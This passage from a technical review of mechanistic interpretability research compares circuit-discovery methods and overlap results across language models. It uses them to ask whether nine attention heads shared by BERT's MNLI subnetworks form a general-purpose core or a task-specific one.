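The result most relevant to BERT's common heads comes from a different search method, Edge Pruning. In its original form, it minimises the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's. Chen and colleagues ran it repeatedly with that loss, and then with a loss that considers only the task's answer:

| Task | Loss | Lowest IoU between runs | Edges in every run | Average edges | Accuracy |
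|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Match full output | 0.340 | 226 | 499 | 96.95% |
| IOI | Task only | 0.064 | 35 | 320 | 98.65% |
| Python documentation | Match full output | 0.344 | 1,570 | 3,428 | 88.25% |
| Python documentation | Task only | 0.109 | 329 | 1,749 | 99.75% |

Matching the full output made the circuits overlap much more. The greater chance overlap between larger circuits explains little of this, since random sets of these sizes would have IoUs below 0.01 for IOI and around 0.03 to 0.05 for the documentation task. Chen and colleagues suggest that a circuit needs extra edges to reproduce GPT-2's probabilities for its whole vocabulary, including words unrelated to the two names. If every run has to keep those edges, the circuits will overlap more than the task requires.

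Bhaskar and colleagues also trained their masks to match the full model's predictions, so some of the nine common heads might have been kept to reproduce BERT's exact probabilities rather than to get the answer right. This effect is probably smaller in BERT than in GPT-2, because MNLI has only three labels while GPT-2 has about 50,000 possible next tokens. It also can't explain why removing some of those heads from the full model lowers accuracy on HANS, since that experiment involved no pruning loss.

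Rerunning the BERT search with a loss based on the correct labels would show how many of the nine heads remain. A stronger test would keep all nine switched off throughout the search, as Chen and colleagues did with their three edges. If the resulting subnetworks still did well on both MNLI and HANS, the nine-head core would be one of several ways to do the task.

Overlap also depends on what replaces a cut edge. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC several times, changing only the order in which it examined the heads within each layer. When cut edges carried activations from another prompt, 29% of the edges found in at least one run appeared in every run. When cut edges were set to zero, only 4% did, although the circuits were about six times larger.

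*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) argues that a circuit depends on the whole estimation procedure as well as the model. The importance scores vary with the sampled inputs, and the final circuit also depends on choices such as the sparsity threshold. The paper notes that studies rarely report how uncertain their circuits are.

### Different circuits that do the same thing

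Two circuits with few edges in common might compute different things, or they might be different selections of edges from the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses a copying task to test which is true. The model reads five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, after which it should produce the target word.

They kept this rule fixed and changed only how common the words were in the model's training data, using four frequency bands and a control that mixed them. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

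The circuits varied a lot. In the largest model, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 for two circuits from the same band and 0.366 for two from different bands. That gap is small, but it was statistically reliable in all five models. From structure alone, one might conclude that the models process rare and common words differently.

Functional tests suggest that these nearly disjoint circuits work in similar ways. The researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those found in only one band. This raised accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on the band the added edges came from. In a separate test, they replaced a model's internal state at the last token with its state from another prompt. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the output then matched the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time. Whether the two prompts came from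 the same band made almost no difference.

The circuits are not completely interchangeable, though. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits found on common words scored 71.7% on rarer ones. The rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the common-word circuits, which may be why they transferred better. In a smaller version of the study that tested subject–verb agreement, circuits again transferred well between frequency bands, but this asymmetry did not appear consistently.

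The core's performance depended heavily on how it was defined. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Edges that appeared in all five recovered 71% in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. If a model has several equivalent routes, each circuit can leave out a different one, so requiring an edge to appear in all five conditions excludes edges that most circuits use.

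BERT's nine common heads come from an even stricter intersection, so the subnetworks could depend on more heads than these nine. Bhaskar and colleagues could check this by running the heads that survive most runs as a subnetwork and measuring its accuracy on MNLI and HANS.

The same study shows how much a component-level test can hide. Keeping every outgoing connection of the components in the strict core, instead of only the selected edges, raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest.

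### Two rules that do use different parts

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also includes a case where its test should not find interchangeable circuits, since a test that always finds them would be uninformative. This case used ten four-layer transformers trained on two rules, with the first token of the prompt indicating which one to use. One rule was to copy a word from the prompt, and the other was to ignore the prompt's context and recall an answer from a memorised table.

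Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of these, removing the attention heads from the last three layers damaged copying but not recall, while removing the MLP layers did the reverse. The researchers therefore established that the two rules depended on different components in these six models before searching for any circuits.

The circuit search also found different circuits for different rules. Circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.789 and worked almost perfectly on each other's data. For circuits for different rules, the average was 0.211, compared with the 0.141 expected from their sizes, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate solutions in a small model built to have them, but this doesn't show that it would find naturally occurring ones in a large pretrained model.

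Overlap alone is hard to interpret. Two ordinary IOI circuits in GPT-2 had an IoU of 18.5%, slightly lower than the 21.1% between circuits for two different rules in these small transformers. Chance overlap differs between the two models, but even after correcting for it, each circuit would still need to be tested on the other's data.

Another approach is to keep only the parts that a search selects reliably. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, repeatedly delete a random part of the dataset, run the search on what remains and keep the edges that it selects nearly every time. If each example has a probability p of being deleted and τ is the required level of agreement, the result is guaranteed to stay the same after up to

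- r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

additions, deletions or replacements in the dataset, with 99.9% confidence. For example, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95 give r = 1.

On IOI, this method reached 100% accuracy with 12.9% of GPT-2's edges, while the ordinary EAP-IG search needed 30%, so many of the edges the ordinary search selected were unnecessary. On a harder version of IOI with shifted test prompts, the stable circuit scored 91% and the ordinary one 85%, with almost the same number of edges. Anani and colleagues also found that stable circuits in image classifiers changed less when they repeated the search on unusual images, which they interpret as convergence on an invariant core. But the guarantee covers small changes to the dataset under one search method, so it doesn't rule out alternative circuits that a search with an overlap penalty might find.

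### Variants of a task that need different circuits

The Pythia experiments changed how common the words were, but not what the model had to do with them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* describes experiments that made larger changes to four tasks, creating versions that differed in grammar, complexity or subject matter, such as IOI with three people instead of two. The researchers used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each version in GPT-2 Small and in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, then tested each circuit on the other versions.

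Of the 136 pairs of versions compared, circuits transferred in both directions for 43, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. One of the tasks was a version of the boxes task that Prakash and colleagues gave to Llama-7B. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

These results are compatible with those from Pythia. All nine pairs from the copying task transferred in both directions, as the Pythia circuits for a similar task mostly did. The failures in both directions came from IOI and the boxes task, where the versions differed in more than word frequency.

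Edge overlap was again a weak indicator of function. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that did not transfer. A one-way transfer could mean that one circuit contains the other's mechanism and adds to it, as the shared-core account predicts for subnetworks that generalise. It could also mean that two different mechanisms partly overlap.

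A faithful circuit can also contain more than one mechanism. When the researchers mixed arithmetic with the boxes task, a single circuit for Llama-3.1-8B had a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. The arithmetic circuit alone scored −0.17 on boxes, which is worse than no circuit. MNLI is also a mixture, because the word-overlap rule works on most of its examples and fails on a few. A BERT subnetwork that matches the full model on MNLI could therefore contain both the shortcut and part of a separate solution for the exceptions.

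HANS differs from ordinary MNLI examples mainly in sentence structure, so it is more like these task variants than like the Pythia frequency bands. BERT's subnetworks perform about equally well on MNLI but very differently on HANS, so they are not interchangeable. Even if they all need the nine common heads, the parts that differ between them change what they compute.

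## Whether the common parts are specific to the task

BERT's nine common heads might do work that almost any task requires, such as marking where one sentence ends and the next begins. If so, even unrelated solutions would share them, and the overlap would not show that the general solution builds on the shallow one. The QQP model also relies on five of these heads, but both tasks compare two sentences, so this doesn't show whether other kinds of tasks would need them.

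### Circuits for six different tasks

Li and Subramani measured how much circuits overlap between tasks that have little in common. They used five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the two-names task (IOI), multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. A task's circuit consisted of the components that scored in the top 10% for at least half of 1,000 examples. They also built circuits from individual MLP neurons in the same way. They then repeated everything with a second scoring method, relevance patching (RelP), which calculates gradients differently from EAP-IG.

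They then measured three properties, using 200 new examples per task for the accuracies:

- Reuse is the share of an example's own top-scoring parts that belong to the task's circuit, averaged over examples.
- Necessity is the extra accuracy lost by removing the circuit rather than a random set of the same size and mix of parts, divided by the full model's accuracy.
- The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed, minus the average loss when each of the other five circuits is removed.

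| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average Jaccard index between tasks | 0.56 | about 0.38 | near 0 | near 0 |
| Specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

With EAP-IG, a task's component circuit recurs across examples and matters for accuracy, but removing another task's circuit lowers accuracy almost as much. Neuron circuits are much more specific to their task, but they hardly describe the task as a whole, because the model relies mostly on neurons outside the circuit for each example. The gap between removing a task's own circuit and removing another task's was similar when parts were replaced with their mean instead of zero, at 1.6 points for EAP-IG components and 36.1 for neurons.

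The RelP component results are harder to interpret. Removing those circuits did little more damage than removing random parts, so a small gap is weaker evidence about whether the tasks share a mechanism. The gap also varies by model, averaging 5.4 points overall but about 13 points in the two Gemma models and close to zero in the other three.

Li and Subramani also divided each pair of EAP-IG circuits into shared and exclusive components, using only components that appeared for every example. Removing the shared components caused the largest drop in accuracy on every task except addition. Removing the components exclusive to addition's circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, removing the exclusive components harmed other tasks about as much as, or more than, the task itself.

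A part can recur because it handles the format of the prompt. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis in Gemma 2 2B using features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features at a time. For IOI, accuracy stayed at 100% when they removed the 256 features that recurred across examples, but the probability of the correct name fell sharply when they removed each example's own top-scoring features. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between examples. Some of BERT's common heads could similarly reflect the two-sentence format.

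### MLP layers account for much of the overlap

The average Jaccard index of 0.56 overstates how much the tasks share attention heads. In Gemma 2 2B, a typical EAP-IG circuit has 24 components, about 22 of them MLP layers. The model has only 26 MLP layers, so two such circuits must share at least 18 of them. Removing 22 MLP layers would probably ruin the model for any task, so the specificity gap would be small whichever circuit they came from. The random control can't correct for this because there are only about four MLP layers outside the circuit to choose from.

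The overlap between heads is easier to see in Llama-3.2-3B. Its addition circuit contains all 28 MLP layers and about 29 of the model's 672 heads. Based on the circuit sizes Li and Subramani report, it shares an average of 26 components with each of the other circuits. About 18 of these must be MLP layers, which leaves about 8 heads. Fewer than 2 would be expected by chance, so unrelated tasks do share heads, but only about a quarter of those in the addition circuit. The Jaccard index is about 0.29 for all components and 0.13 for heads alone.

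Llama's circuits for all six tasks share 14 MLP layers but only three heads. One of these heads is the attention sink. Another, in layer 15, sends 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt, much of it to whatever the task is about: digits in addition, true-or-false values in Boolean logic and names in IOI. The third attends to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions. These descriptions are based only on attention patterns, from 16 prompts per task.

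The overlap between heads is the more relevant comparison for BERT's nine common heads. This overlap makes a general-purpose core plausible, but it isn't enough reason to expect one.

### Overlap as evidence of a shared algorithm

Earlier work treated overlap as a sign that two tasks use the same procedure. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared IOI with a task about coloured objects in GPT-2 Medium. A prompt in the second task might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask what colour the pencil is. Using path patching, they found that both tasks follow three steps:

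1. Some heads detect a repeated word, which is a name in IOI and the object in the coloured-objects question.
2. Other heads use the repetition to guide later attention. In IOI, "inhibition" heads steer it away from the repeated name. In the colour task, "content gatherer" heads pass on which object the question is about.
3. "Mover" heads copy the chosen name or colour to the output.

The two circuits shared 25 heads. The IOI circuit had four others and the colour task circuit had three, so their Jaccard index was 25/32, or 78%.

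The model got only 49.6% of the colour questions right, although it always chose one of the three listed colours. Merullo and colleagues suspected that the IOI inhibition heads were active but attending to the wrong places. They forced these three heads to attend to the two wrong colours, along with one head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%. The rise alone isn't strong evidence, since the intervention requires knowing which colours are wrong. The mover heads provide better evidence. The researchers had not altered them, yet they paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the IOI circuit. So the two tasks share both the heads and working connections between them.

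Li and Subramani object that studies like this one don't separate a shared algorithm from parts that every task needs. But Merullo and colleagues partly checked this in an appendix by tracing circuits for two less related tasks, choosing a plausible end year for an event and naming a country's capital. Only 3 of the 18 components in the end-year circuit were also in the IOI circuit, as were 4 of the 16 in the capitals circuit. Most of the shared parts were heads that match repeated text or copy words. An overlap of 78% between heads is well above the overlap with these less related tasks in the same model.

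The overlap also depends on model size. The two tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet at least half of the ten IOI heads in each model had the same function in the colour task. A larger model may have more heads that can perform each step, so it can use different heads to carry out the same procedure for each task.

Mondorf and colleagues compared circuits for ten string-editing operations in a transformer with 58 million parameters, using single activations as units, which are much finer than whole heads. Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.20 to 0.30, while the circuits for reversing a string, swapping its ends and shifting it had values of 0.36 to 0.42. Some of this overlap is chance, since two random sets that each contain a third of the activations would have an index of 0.20. More overlap also did not mean that one circuit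 could do another's task. The reverse, swap and shift circuits overlapped heavily but transferred worse than several others.

Two of the study's results resemble a core with additions. The copy circuit was the smallest and lay largely inside the others. The circuit for repeating a string got 90% of copying examples right, but the copy circuit could not repeat strings. Combining circuits also produced new abilities. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could do the "echo" task, which repeats only the last symbol, but the union of the two reached 78%. However, all ten operations rearrange or copy symbols, so the study has no unrelated task for comparison and can't show how much of the overlap is generic.

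### The same heads with different inputs

A head that two tasks share may do different things in each. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models three facts about which nodes in a small graph were connected. In one task they asked whether the connection in fact 1 was present, and in another they asked about fact 2. The facts stayed the same, so any change in a head's behaviour had to come from the task.

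In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, adding the average difference between the model's early activations under the two instructions made the model answer as if the question were about fact 2, even though the written instruction still asked about fact 1. This happened on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed, counting edits in both directions. Random edits of the same kind changed no answers.

To see what two selected heads responded to, Mohapatra and Bassett changed each fact in turn and measured how much each head's output changed. In Gemma, fact 2's share of the total response rose by 79 percentage points in the earlier head and 97 points in the later one. In Qwen, the increases were 69 and 92 points. A study that only listed important heads would have missed this change. At a more abstract level, though, both heads might have a single role, passing on whichever fact the task requires.

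No single head controlled the switch, since restoring either head to its original output reversed less than 2% of the shift in the answer. The two tasks are also nearly identical, so the experiment shows how a shared head can serve closely related tasks but does not show that unrelated tasks use the same heads.

Something similar could happen in BERT without any written instruction, because pruning an earlier head changes the input to later common heads. So the nine common heads could respond to different information in a rule-following subnetwork than in a generalising one, even though their weights are the same in both.

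### What an unrelated task would show about BERT

Bhaskar and colleagues used other heads of the same fine-tuned model as the control in their ablations. That control can't show whether the common heads are important for a reason specific to comparing sentences.

Prasanna and colleagues compared the BERT heads that survived pruning on nine language tasks and found overlaps that were modest but above chance. The overlaps didn't follow the type of task. MRPC, a paraphrase dataset, overlapped more with MNLI than with QQP, another paraphrase dataset. Prasanna and colleagues suggest that shared heuristics might be responsible, but they don't test this.

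*The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* (2020) found stronger signs of a general-purpose subnetwork at the level of individual weights. It pruned BERT using only the pretraining task of predicting hidden words, then fine-tuned the remaining weights on ten other tasks. For each task, it used the highest sparsity at which a subnetwork chosen for that task still matched the full model. The pretraining subnetwork did as well on five tasks and came within half a point on three more. On MNLI at 70% sparsity, both subnetworks scored 82.6%. These results show which weights are a good starting point for fine-tuning, but because the weights adapt during that step, they don't show which ones a finished model uses.

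A direct control would be to fine-tune the same pretrained BERT on another task, such as judging whether a film review is positive, then prune it with the same seeds and sparsities and find its common heads. If it also had nine, about 0.6 of them would match the nine from MNLI by chance, on average. An overlap of six or seven would suggest that the core is largely general-purpose.

Removing the review model's common heads from the MNLI model would be more informative. If HANS accuracy fell about as much as it does when the MNLI model loses its own common heads, the dependence would not be specific to sentence comparison. The comparison would also need to use the heads that differ between the two sets, since removing the same heads twice would add no information.

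The existing ablations suggest that some layers' common heads may be more task-specific than others'. Removing a single common head in layers 2 to 4 hardly affects MNLI accuracy, so these heads are probably not all essential to every task, unless other heads can take over. The common heads in layers 8 to 10 seem more likely to be general-purpose, since removing either of two of them does affect accuracy.

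If the whole core turned out to be general-purpose, "heuristic" would be the wrong name for it, because many other solutions would use the same heads as the heuristic. But the MNLI model's generalisation would still depend on the core, since the model would lose much of its accuracy on HANS without some of those heads.

The explanation of how BERT comes to generalise would change more. The shortcut it learns early in fine-tuning and the general solution could each draw on abilities from pretraining, and could even compete while using the same heads, so BERT might not generalise by extending the shortcut.

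### Whether sharing parts helps a model generalise

If general-purpose parts carry over from one task to another, sharing them might help a model handle unfamiliar data. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this with length generalisation, the ability to solve longer problems than those in training. They trained small transformers, with six layers of six heads, to add numbers of up to 16 digits. Models trained only on this task could not add longer numbers. But when they also trained the models on two parts of addition, finding the carries and adding digits without carrying, using numbers of up to 32 digits, some models could add the longer numbers too.

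Training on a task with the same format, in which the model only had to copy the first number, did not help with addition, so exposure to longer inputs was not enough. The transfer was also unreliable. Results varied widely across five random seeds, and accuracy on 17- to 32-digit numbers fluctuated during training.

Cai and colleagues used these fluctuations to look for a link with shared heads. At each of several checkpoints, they removed every head in turn and recorded how much accuracy fell on each task. They then compared the two tasks' results:

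- difference in head use = average over the 36 heads of |drop on task A − drop on task B|

In related arithmetic tasks, this difference was smaller at checkpoints where the tasks generalised to similar lengths. The same was true of string tasks, but not of addition paired with the copying control. A second measure, the difference between the heads' attention patterns, tracked generalisation in the arithmetic tasks but not in the string tasks.

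These are correlations between checkpoints, and the measure of head use could produce some of the correlation by itself. If a model fails at long additions, removing a head can't lower its accuracy on them further, so the drops in accuracy would be near zero for every head and would look different from those for a task the model can do. Once the model succeeds at both tasks, both sets of drops can be large. This would matter if the researchers measured the drops on long inputs. Comparing attention patterns avoids this problem but gives the less consistent result. To show that sharing heads causes transfer, researchers would need to prevent the tasks from sharing heads and see whether the transfer disappears.

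Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, asks a related question about a single task: does a model that uses the same circuit for different versions of the task generalise better? Instead of choosing which edges belong to a circuit, Sun gives every edge a score:

- c(e) = average change in the performance measure when edge e is ablated

The stability between two versions of a task is the Spearman rank correlation between their edge scores. Sun calculated edge scores for Gemma 2 2B on 64 versions of addition, one for each combination of one to eight digits in the first and second numbers. With a correlation of 0.6 as the threshold, the versions fell into about five groups. Additions with a longer first number were in a different group from those with a longer second number. Swapping the numbers also changed accuracy, in some cases by more than 20 percentage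 points, even though the answer stays the same.

In a second case, Sun had phi-1.5, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, evaluate logical expressions. Adding parentheses to expressions that contained only "not" and a truth value lowered accuracy by 40%, even though the correct answers stayed the same. The model's circuits for expressions with and without parentheses also differed significantly.

The circuits also differed for expressions that mixed "not" and "and", but accuracy on these expressions was steady. Sun counts this difference as a good sign, because parentheses can change the value of such expressions. That is reasonable, but it means circuit stability predicts generalisation only if someone already knows which versions of a task should use the same procedure.

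Sun also found that asking Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to reason step by step raised both accuracy and circuit stability on sports questions. The "versions" here were random fifths of the same dataset, so the result mostly concerns how much the estimated circuit varies from sample to sample. Step-by-step reasoning could reduce that variation just by making the prompts more alike.

A circuit can also be stable across datasets when the subnetwork fails to generalise. A BERT subnetwork that always follows the word-overlap rule could use the same heads in the same way on MNLI and HANS. Its circuit would be highly stable, but the subnetwork would still get nearly all of the non-entailment examples in HANS wrong.
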